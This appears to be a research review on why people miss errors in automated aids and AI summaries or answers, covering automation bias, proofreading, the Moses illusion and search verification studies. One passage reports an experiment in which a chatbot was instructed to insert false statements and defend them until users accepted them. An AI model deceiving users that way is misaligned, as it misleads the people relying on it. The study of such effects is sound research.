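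Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that a machine's steady performance can make people less watchful. Their participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automated routine dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to handle any malfunctions it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants noticed 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the routine was their only task, participants noticed nearly every failure in both conditions.

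This last result suggests that people stop checking because something else needs their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey drew a similar conclusion in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They described automation bias and complacency (monitoring a machine too little) as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. They found that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

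People can be inattentive even when they look at the right information. Later simulator experiments suggest that people make commission errors in three ways: they skip some of the checks, they see the contradicting information and discount it, or they look straight at it without taking it in. A log of which sources users open would reveal only the first. In the lease example, a manager could scroll past the email that moves the deadline to 5 June and still believe the summary's date of 12 June.

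### Training, accountability and a second person

Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also heard about automation bias and the errors it leads to. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

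Only the explanation of automation bias made a measurable difference. Students who had heard it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) after ordinary training. Students who were told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than ordinary training, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had no effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check, whereas they get no prompt when the aid misses an event. If the same holds for summaries, training would help readers catch false statements more than missing ones.

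Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs in this experiment were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. The second student shared responsibility for monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do, just as a real co-pilot has other duties. Wolfe and colleagues also found that pairing people didn't help in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies, including paired searchers and enforced slowness. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Software that plants test errors among real outputs relies on the same principle. Copying a colleague into a thread is therefore a weak safeguard if both people read the same summary.

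The results on accountability are mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful people may be more inclined to feel responsible. In a separate experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The professional pilots may already have felt too responsible for the treatment to add much. Product terms that make users responsible for checking are weaker than either treatment, since few users will have read them.

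The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. People who say they checked a summary against its source may be sincere but wrong, which is another reason to log what they opened.

### When it is rational not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that many of these experiments could not show complacency. A person who has several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so the best plan is to check each according to how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do. Under this plan, the person seldom checks a very reliable machine and will miss some failures that happen between checks. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked less often than the plan required, which researchers cannot determine by counting misses alone.

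Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered part of this objection in 2008 by listing in advance every reading that participants would need to verify an automated diagnosis. On average, participants looked at fewer readings than they needed. Their checks were therefore incomplete, but a complete check may not have been worth the effort.

Skitka's results are harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet they followed most of the wrong ones, even though they could easily have checked accurate gauges. They did have some reason to rely on the aid, since they also had a demanding joystick task and only course credit at stake.

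For summaries, the comparison is simple enough to work through. Checking pays on average when

prevalence × chance that the check finds the error × loss from missing it > cost of the check.

The reader from the previous section has 1,250 summaries a year, 4% of them with serious errors. Reading the original thread takes three minutes and reveals the error 80% of the time. Checking every summary would take 62.5 hours a year and catch 40 of the 50 errors, or about 94 minutes per error caught. If a typical missed error takes less than 94 minutes to fix, checking every summary takes more time than it saves. The table gives this break-even loss for a slower and a faster check.

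| Time per check | Serious errors in 4% of summaries | Serious errors in 1% of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, to read the thread | 94 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 15 seconds, to read one passage | 8 minutes | 31 minutes |

Most errors in office email probably waste less than six hours, so a reader with a good summariser and no quick way to check it is right to accept most summaries unchecked. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore holds for much of everyday use. The speed of a check matters because cutting it from three minutes to 15 seconds makes checking worthwhile for errors that waste a twelfth as much time.

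The loss from a particular email can differ greatly from the average, though. Suppose that missing the lease deadline would cost the manager's firm £5,000, and that the manager's time is worth £40 an hour, so a three-minute check costs £2. If 4% of such summaries have the date wrong, the check saves an expected 0.04 × 0.8 × £5,000, or £160. It would remain worthwhile until fewer than one such summary in 2,000 had the date wrong. The best plan is to check very few summaries, but always the ones with a lot at stake.

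That plan requires the reader to recognise from the summary that the stakes are high, which is impossible if the summary leaves out the deadline. It also requires a rough idea of how often the summaries are wrong, and the reader's estimate will not include errors that nobody notices. Even a well-informed reader may check too little if someone else, such as a client or patient, would bear the loss.

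### How far the findings apply to summaries

Of the three effects, the vigilance decrement applies least to summaries, because people read a summary in seconds and then do something else, rather than watching a steady stream of events for two hours. A similar decline could affect someone who clears 80 threads after a holiday or reviews AI output all day, and breaks may help them more than reminders to concentrate.

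The rarity of failures carries over from machine monitoring to AI summaries. So does competition for attention, since people use summaries because they have other work to do. Skitka's students are the closest match to people reading AI summaries, because their aid was right most of the time and they had accurate information within reach. But their task was easier. They could tell whether the aid was wrong by glancing at a gauge, whereas someone checking a summary must open another document, find the right passage and understand it.

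Errors in text are also harder to see than visual targets. Anyone who looks long enough at a cluttered picture can find the tool in it, but looking longer at the lease summary won't show a reader that the date is wrong. For the same reason, an equivalent of Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, such as an "undo send" button, helps only people who realise just after sending that something was wrong, and most readers of a false summary do not.

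Feedback is the hardest feature of the experiments to apply to AI summaries. Readers seldom learn that they have missed an error, and if they miss a deadline because of one, they may blame a colleague or their own memory. Based on Caruso and colleagues' analysis, this lack of feedback should weaken the prevalence effect. But participants without feedback in those experiments knew that there were targets and that their job was to find them, so they had reason to suspect they had missed some. An email user hasn't been given the job of finding errors, and after reading hundreds of summaries without noticing one, may well conclude that there are hardly any.

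### Why a better summariser may lower the catch rate

If people demand more evidence as errors become rarer, improving a summariser should reduce the share of its remaining errors that users catch. The formula for the best threshold, β*, in the previous section shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reader's sensitivity stays at d′ = 2, the values and costs balance, and the reader always uses the best threshold. In signal detection theory, the criterion is then c = ln(β*) ÷ d′, and the catch rate is the proportion of the standard normal distribution below d′/2 − c.

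| Prevalence | β* | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 summaries | False alarms per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 4% | 24 | 28% | 29 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

The catch rate falls by more than three quarters even though the reader is just as able to tell errors from correct statements. Real readers will not follow the formula exactly, and many don't know the prevalence, but the visual search experiments also found a drop. If the remaining errors were also subtler, so that d′ dropped to 1.5, the catch rate at 1% prevalence would be about 1%.

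As in the previous section's example, the number of missed errors still falls, here from 54 to 9. Improving the summariser increases that number only if users were catching nearly everything before. For example, users who catch 95% of 100 errors per 1,000 summaries miss five, but if a better model makes only 10 errors and they catch 40% of them, they miss six. Few email readers are likely to catch 95% of errors to begin with, so most would still miss fewer with a better model. The greater danger is that people may then rely on summaries of documents such as contracts, which they would once have read in full and where each missed error does more harm.

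Experience with a tool may strengthen the effect. In simulator studies, failures that people noticed changed their behaviour more than a run of good results did. A user who catches an error early may therefore stay wary for some time, while one who misses it sees only a tool that seems to work. In Skitka's data, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), which fits this pattern. But the cause could run the other way, because students who spotted more wrong instructions would have counted more.

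A direct test with a language model would give separate groups the same planted errors at different rates. This would be expensive at realistic rates because a reasonably precise estimate needs about 320 encounters with errors. If 1% of summaries contained an error, that would take 32,000 readings, or 1,280 people reading 25 summaries each. At 20%, 64 people would be enough, but they would probably be much more suspicious than users of a good product.

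## Why readers miss wrong statements in fluent text

People sometimes overlook statements that contradict what they know, even when they read every word. A manager who negotiated a new lease date will often notice if a summary gets it wrong, but may still miss the error. Research on proofreading and trick questions explains why readers miss such errors.

### Misspellings and errors of meaning

Proofreaders find some kinds of error far more easily than others. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people four passages of about 350 words, each with 24 errors. In two of the passages, participants had to find the errors themselves.

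| Kind of error | Example | Found and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that forms a non-word | "graeter" for "greater" | 76% |
| Grammar, often a real word in the wrong form | "can produces" | 63% |
| Meaning | "moon" for "sun" | 39% |

People had more trouble noticing errors than correcting them. They overlooked 39% of the unmarked errors. In the other two passages, where Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, they failed to correct only 7%. Marking helped most with errors of meaning, raising the share corrected by 37 percentage points, about twice the gain for the other kinds.

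A misspelling is visible within a single word, and practised readers recognise it automatically. To see that a correctly spelled word such as "moon" is wrong, the reader has to combine it with the words around it, which takes attention. Earlier studies that Shafto reviews found that background noise makes people worse at finding errors that depend on context, but not at finding misspellings. The older half of Shafto's participants, aged 64 to 79, found as many misspellings as the students but fewer errors of grammar and meaning.

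People reading summaries probably catch even fewer errors than the 39% caught in Shafto's study. Shafto's participants knew that there were errors and had seven minutes for a text that takes less than two to read. They could also spot many of the errors from context or common knowledge, whereas if a lease summary gives a date that is a week late, nothing else in the summary conflicts with it.

Language models rarely make spelling or grammatical errors, so nearly all their errors are wrong statements, the kind proofreaders miss most. Their fluency also removes a cue that readers use with human writers. A reader might check the figures in a colleague's note if it is full of typing mistakes, because it looks hurried, but a model's text is spelled just as well when it contains a wrong date.

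Typos don't seem to make people read a sentence more closely. In three studies reported in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) put a typo in, or left a word out of, questions that also contained an error of meaning. The extra mistake distracted people from the error of meaning, and there was no clear evidence that it prompted deeper reading. If typos do protect readers, it is probably because readers come to distrust the writer and look up the facts elsewhere.

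### Reading one's own writing

Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, found that people had more difficulty detecting errors in their own essays than in someone else's. This is probably because writers know what each sentence is supposed to say and so predict the words instead of reading them. Readers in general overlook more misspellings in words that are easy to predict from context.

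Other studies found that familiarity helps. In Levy and Begin's experiments (*Proofreading familiar text*, 1984), people found errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes a study in which 36 people wrote an essay and then searched for a particular letter in their own text and in another participant's. They missed the letter less often in their own.

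These results are compatible if familiarity has two effects. Someone who already understands a passage has more attention left for its details, which helps. But writers can also see what they expect instead of what is on the page, and so miss errors. A letter search would not reveal this second effect, because the letter is usually where the writer expects it. Writers also make some mistakes out of ignorance, and rereading will not expose a misspelling that the writer believes is correct.

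When users read a summary of a document they wrote, the content is familiar but the wording is new. They can't run through the sentences from memory, and they know enough to object to a contradiction, so they should be among the best people to check the summary.

Writers can also miss errors in a summary of their own work because they already know what it should say. Suppose a manager writes a report advising the firm to take a lease only if the rent stays below £3,000 a month, and the summary gives the recommendation without the condition. The manager remembers the limit and may read it into the summary, while a director who sees only the summary will think the advice was unconditional. After a few weeks, the manager may remember that there was a limit but not whether it was £3,000 or £3,500, and so may also miss a wrong figure.

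### The Moses illusion

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this failure to notice a wrong but related word a semantic illusion, or the Moses illusion.

Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Across four such questions, people who knew the correct fact still answered as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time. When participants instead judged statement versions of the questions true or false, the figure fell to 27%. People reading a summary also see statements, but they are not usually judging whether each one is true.

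The illusion also persists when the correct response is listed as an option. In an experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 200 people online answered 40 questions, half of them distorted in this way. Every question included the option that it could not be answered in its present form. Participants gave the ordinary answer to 53% of the distorted questions. The figure was 52% for questions about facts they stated correctly in a later test, so not knowing the facts explains almost none of these errors.

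Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that rule out three simple explanations:

- **Politeness.** People might notice the error and answer what the questioner meant. But participants were faster and more accurate when told to ignore such slips than when told to report them. If they were noticing the errors anyway, reporting them should have been the easier task.
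- **Skipping the word.** People spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it.
- **Failing to retrieve the fact.** Studying the correct sentence beforehand helped people answer faster and more accurately, but they caught no more errors.

The remaining explanation is *partial matching*, in which a reader compares a sentence with what is in memory and accepts it if enough of the features agree. A reader can accept a question about Moses's ark because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God. Nobody accepts the same question about Richard Nixon, who has too little in common with Noah. Partial matching usually works well because people seldom state a fact exactly as someone else remembers it.

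The theory predicts that people will miss more errors when the wrong word is closer to the right one. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of experiments that support this prediction. In a Dutch study, people missed 29% of closely related substitutions and 16% of more distant ones. People can also miss an error when two names are similar. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) found that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he set foot on the moon.

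People are also more likely to miss an error when it fits the situation described. In Barton and Sanford's 1993 experiments, also listed in Büttner's table, people were asked where the survivors of an accident should be buried. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed that survivors would not be buried when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so they looked less closely at who was being buried.

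Language models typically make errors by substituting a similar detail that fits the context, such as the wrong colleague's name or a date from the same email thread. For example, a summary might give a manager the sentence "The lease is due on 12 June" when the deadline is 5 June. The document, the people and the month all match what the manager remembers, and the manager once read the date 12 June in the agent's first email. The manager can therefore accept the sentence despite knowing the correct deadline. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) report in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that overlooking such errors can damage what people later remember.

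### What reduces the illusion

Researchers have tried many ways to make people notice the wrong word. The table shows the share of errors people missed with and without some of these methods.

| Change | Missed without it | Missed with it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing the wrong word ("It was Moses who...") instead of another | 34% | 9% | Brédart and Modolo, 1988 |
| First asking about something that sets the wrong person apart ("What sea did Moses part?") | 42% | 30% | Kamas and colleagues |
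| Printing the wrong word in capitals | 34% | 25% | Kamas and colleagues |
| Studying the correct fact beforehand | 35% | 31% | Reder and Kusbit, 1991 |
| Looking only for errors, without answering | 37% | 38% | Kamas and colleagues |

Stressing the incorrect word in a statement seems to be the best remedy, but Brédart and Modolo did not test whether this also made people reject correct statements. Kamas and colleagues did test this with capital letters. Capitals made people slightly better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, but also more likely to object to any question with a word in capitals. In one experiment, people rejected 9% of sound questions when the key word was in capitals and 4% when it was not. Even when the exact word was emphasized, people missed a quarter of the errors.

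Looking only for errors mostly made people more willing to reject questions. Participants with only this task rejected 62% of the distorted questions, while those who also had to answer the questions rejected 40%. (The shares missed are almost equal because people who had to answer could also say "don't know".) But participants who only looked for errors also rejected more of the sound questions, 11% compared with 5%, and were not reliably better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. In the phishing experiment, however, informed participants did become better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones. The two results need not conflict, since everyone in the Moses experiments already knew to expect errors.

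Making text harder to read involves a similar trade-off. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that people noticed more distorted questions in a difficult font but also answered fewer undistorted questions correctly. Readers seemed to rely less on their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. A summary in a difficult font would also take longer to read, which would defeat much of its purpose.

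Offering readers money for accuracy has little effect on whether they notice errors, so someone who badly wants to avoid mistakes may still miss them. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports two experiments, each with about 300 students, in which some could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. The highest payment reduced the Moses illusion by about 16% in one experiment and had no reliable effect in the other. It did not raise the number of correct answers in either. In the second experiment, students with more at stake skipped more questions, which suggests that they became more cautious but no better at finding the error.

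Expertise does help. Cantor and Marsh (2017) had graduate students in biology and history look for errors in questions from both fields, and the students were less susceptible to the illusion in their own field. Presumably, the more readers know about Noah, the less Moses seems to match. By the same reasoning, a manager who spent a week arguing over the lease date would be more likely to notice a wrong one than a manager who was only copied in.

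### Brain responses to errors that people miss

People who miss an error might still partly notice it. If so, an interface might only need to make them aware of a doubt they already have. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp.

In one study, 27 participants aged 19 to 30 looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it, one word every 0.75 seconds, and judged whether it matched. Each person judged 120 sentences written by an AI model, half of which contained a hallucination such as a wrong object or number. On average, they were right 84% of the time. They recognised between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the kind, which implies that they wrongly rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences.

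When people recognised a hallucination, the wrong word produced a stronger brain response than accurate words did, and the difference appeared about a tenth of a second after the word was shown. Researchers associate the early part of the response with attention, the part around 400 milliseconds with fitting a word's meaning into its context, and the part around 600 milliseconds with reconsidering it. When people missed a hallucination, their response did not differ significantly from that to accurate words at any stage or in any region of the scalp.

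Zhu and colleagues also trained programs to use the recordings to detect hallucinated words. They scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best program scored 0.94 for hallucinations the participant had recognised, but only about 0.5 for those the participant had missed.

This does not prove that the brain fails to register missed errors. The study was large enough to detect medium or large differences but could easily have missed small ones. The accuracy figures suggest that each participant missed only about seven hallucinations, and an average over so few words is noisy. The responses at around 400 milliseconds are especially hard to interpret, because those to missed hallucinations did not differ reliably from those to either recognised hallucinations or accurate words. The lack of a reliable difference from recognised hallucinations led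 Zhu and colleagues to suggest that people may register the conflict subconsciously, but the data also fit the possibility that they do not register it.

The study also does not show that a weak response causes people to miss an error. The participants' task was to find mismatches, and people respond strongly to whatever they are looking for, so finding a mismatch could have caused part of the response. The missed hallucinations may also have been subtler than the ones people caught. A stronger test would compare responses to the same wrong word in people who caught it and people who missed it, and would include many more misses than this study had.

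The accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because participants had just seen the picture and knew they had to judge every sentence, and half the sentences contained an error. The study found no hidden doubts for a designer's prompt to draw out, so a question such as "Does this look right?" will probably help only if it makes the reader compare the summary with the source.

### Why omissions are harder to see

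Every error in these experiments appeared in the text. If a summary leaves out that the lease is conditional on insurance, the remaining sentences are all true and match the manager's memory, so reading more slowly will not reveal the omission. To notice it, the manager has to remember the condition unprompted or go back to the thread.

Recalling a fact is usually harder than recognising it. The manager might recognise the insurance condition immediately on seeing it, but not think of it when reading a summary that omits it. Someone who hasn't read the thread can't recall the condition and would have to check the source to find it.

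A summary is also meant to leave things out, so a missing fact is not in itself a sign of error. Suppose the 23 emails about the lease contain 40 facts and the summary gives six. Perhaps only one of the 34 omitted facts matters. A reader who notices a missing fact must still decide whether it belonged in the summary, and usually it did not.

Readers can notice some omissions because they know what to expect. Anyone who has dealt with leases expects a date, a rent and a list of conditions, and may notice when a summary has no date. These expectations don't help them notice that an unusual fact is missing, such as the landlord's remark in the ninth email that roof repairs will close the office for two weeks in August, even though such a fact may be the main reason to read the thread.

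Readers therefore probably catch omissions less often than they catch wrong words. More careful reading is unlikely to close the gap, just as training did not help Skitka's students notice events that their aid did not flag. Showing readers what the summary left out might help more, because they would then only have to recognise the important fact when they saw it.

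## Catching errors in answers about unfamiliar subjects

Suppose the manager who is renting the office asks an AI search engine how much notice a business tenant must give. If the manager doesn't know the subject, they can catch a wrong answer only by checking another source. People rarely seem to do that in everyday searches. In experiments, people who are shown the evidence become more doubtful of false answers, but often not enough to reject them.

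### How often people open the sources

The best evidence on everyday searches comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let Pew record it during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on one of its cited sources in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview, and ended their browsing session in 26%, compared with 16%. Pew first publicised the findings in 2025, in *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

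Questions and longer queries are more likely to produce an overview, and people might click less after such queries anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore controlled for the type of query and each person's habits, and the differences remained. Their data can't prove that overviews cause people to click less, but the results are consistent with Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, which found that overviews do reduce clicking.

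The 1% figure probably understates how often people check. The researchers counted only the next page each person opened and the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have cited different pages. Some people may also have checked by opening an ordinary result or searching again. But even if every click on a source or result was a check, people checked a linked page on only about 9% of visits.

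People click more when they have come to read the sources. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. All saw the usual list of articles, and some also saw an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. Readers shown the answer opened a cited article after about 14% of searches, but their clicks on the ordinary list fell by 21 percentage points, so they read fewer articles per search than the other group. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for more detail as well as to verify the answer, so the 14% does not measure how often they checked it.

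In a user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), chatbot users also often accepted answers without looking at any references, even from Qwen, whose references were less accurate. They used references most with ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time.

*AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports much higher figures from the market research company GWI, which found that daily users of AI Overviews click on sources 50% of the time and occasional users 14%. GWI mainly runs surveys, so these figures may be self-reported, and self-reports are a poor guide to how often people check.

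Click rates also depend on the query. Google now shows website owners how often people click through from its AI features. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) reports that some owners see lower rates than in ordinary search, some the same and some higher. But in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, Montti (2026) describes a study of over 1,000 users that found that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, sent fewer clicks to websites.

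*Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which visitors who clicked through from searches with and without AI summaries showed no measurable difference in how long they stayed on the site or how often they returned to the search. This gives no sign that people who still click when they see a summary are especially careful readers.

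### What makes people decide to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who checks a chatbot's answers and when. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. These answers were right about half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot questions, click a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

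Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 checked some of the answers, although the researchers classed 115 as selective checkers based on their written accounts of how they decided. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

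Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked somewhat more often when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but that judgment was a poor guide because it also led them to reject correct answers. On an unfamiliar subject, a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one, so participants seem to have checked from habit rather than in response to errors.

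Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate either. This is probably because Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could appear to confirm them. For example, several sources wrongly say that elephants were the first non-primates to pass the mirror test. Dolphins were the first, in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous. Real chatbot errors can arise in the same way, since chatbots search the same web.

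People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using them as an alternative way to check. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who consult several tools may therefore be more accurate for some other reason.

The chatbot's tone mattered too. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" According to the paper's statistical model, a typical participant would accept about 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because the effect on correct ones narrowly missed statistical significance. But acceptance of correct answers also rose, from about 75% to 85%, which is nearly as large an effect in the model. Warmth therefore probably changes people's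 criterion, making them readier to accept any answer.

The study is better evidence of who checks than of how often they check. The questions were hard, a search button was always in view, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Many people also left the study when asked to install the extension.

### How much search results help

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people interpret search results. They showed each of 560 US adults nine general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three of the answers were accurate, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. The researchers generated the answers in August 2024 and confirmed that the hallucinations were false.

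One group of 191 people saw only the questions and answers. Another 192 also saw the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 had to run a Google search themselves, using a ready-made query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The table shows the average ratings.

| | Accurate answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
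|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated minor hallucinations only 0.32 points below accurate answers. The gap grew to 0.62 when people were given search results and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Ratings of accurate answers did not fall, so people became better at telling false answers from true ones, not just more suspicious of every answer.

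People also became more confident in accurate answers when they searched for themselves, but not when they were given results. The two sets of results were equally relevant and equally likely to contain a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies the evidence for its own answer.

Even with search results, people rated minor hallucinations about 3.4 on average, which is on the accurate side of the scale. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer, so many people must have had the information they needed but still didn't firmly reject the false answer.

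These ratings can't be converted into catch rates, because an average of 3.4 could mean that nearly everyone was unsure, or that some people were certain the answer was right and others were certain it was wrong. If everyone who accepted an answer rated it 4 and everyone who rejected it rated it 2, the catch rate for minor hallucinations would be 17% without search results and 29% with people's own searches. If they used 5 and 1 instead, the rates would be about 34% and 40%.

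Ordinary users would probably be less doubtful, because nobody asks them to judge accuracy. The models also date from 2024, so their errors may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

Participants also rated the assistant on qualities such as competence and helpfulness. The average rating was 3.55 without search results, 3.34 when participants were given results and 3.33 when they searched for themselves. A company that helps its users check answers may therefore make its product less popular. But two thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, and the extra work of checking may also have annoyed people who had no personal interest in the questions. If a product is usually right, most checks will confirm its answers, which could improve users' opinion of it.

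Searching can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. The results probably differ from Nahar and colleagues' because a search on a general-knowledge question usually turns up the right answer, while a search on a false news story may turn up more pages that repeat it.

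### What people do with planted errors

Liu and colleagues recorded how people worked with a chatbot that gave them false information. They recruited 77 people from two universities and set three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, gave a false ranking in the survival task, 11 false statements about the article and 20 about Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed it to defend these errors if anyone questioned them.

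For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that appeared in the finished work. For the quiz, they compared each person's ranking with and without the chatbot. Five patterns in the recorded clicks, scrolling and typing separated people with low overreliance from those with high overreliance.

| Behaviour | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
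|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Read the task page carefully first | Pattern absent |
| Copying and pasting | One to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text afterwards | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without editing |
| Consulting the chatbot | Read its answer, then ranked the items independently | Returned to its answer for each item |
| Editing | Corrected particular words and phrases | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text |
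| Having doubts | Pattern absent | Paused and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer |

The last pattern shows that suspicion alone is not enough to catch an error. One participant described disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me". People also typed "But there is no air on the moon?" These users noticed a problem but asked the chatbot that had made the error to resolve it, much as the more trusting participants in Yazan and colleagues' study went back to the same chatbot. An ordinary chatbot might have admitted the mistake, so the experiment may exaggerate how often such questions fail.

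The way overreliance is measured also explains part of the pattern in copying. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will carry over more planted errors than someone who writes a short summary, even if neither notices any. Leaving a museum out of the itinerary has the same effect on the score as spotting that its admission price is wrong, so the scores don't measure how often people catch errors.

Time pressure may also have contributed, since the researchers set time limits that participants would need the chatbot's help to meet. The evidence for some patterns is also limited. For example, only nine people showed the pattern of pausing and then accepting. A product team could use heavy pasting as a sign that a user may need help, but not as proof that the user has missed an error.

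### Advice from an organisation's chatbot

People may have more reason to trust a chatbot when an organisation offers it as a source of advice, since an airline, for example, should know its own refund policy. Blanchard and colleagues set out to review how people respond to hallucinations from such chatbots, but found little direct evidence. Most of the 18 studies in their main table tested other uses of AI, such as searching for products, answering quizzes and solving mazes. None compared kinds of content to see whether people are more sceptical of some kinds, such as medical claims.

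Bean and colleagues found that people can do badly even with help from a capable AI model. They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through medical scenarios with a model or with their usual resources. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the same models did so in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone, and did no better than people without a model.

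These figures are not catch rates either, because a user could have left out an important symptom or overlooked a correct suggestion from the model. But they show that a model's accuracy in testing may be a poor predictor of how well people will do when they use it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. To find the error, the passenger would have had to doubt the airline's own answer and search the rest of its site. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

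### Summaries of product reviews

A summary can also influence people by changing the tone of its source, without saying anything they could easily spot as false. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

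The experiment is part of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which Alessa and colleagues presented in December 2025. The experiment measured what people said they would buy, and nothing in Live Science's account suggests that it tested whether they noticed errors. People who read only the summaries could hardly have noticed a change of tone from the original text.

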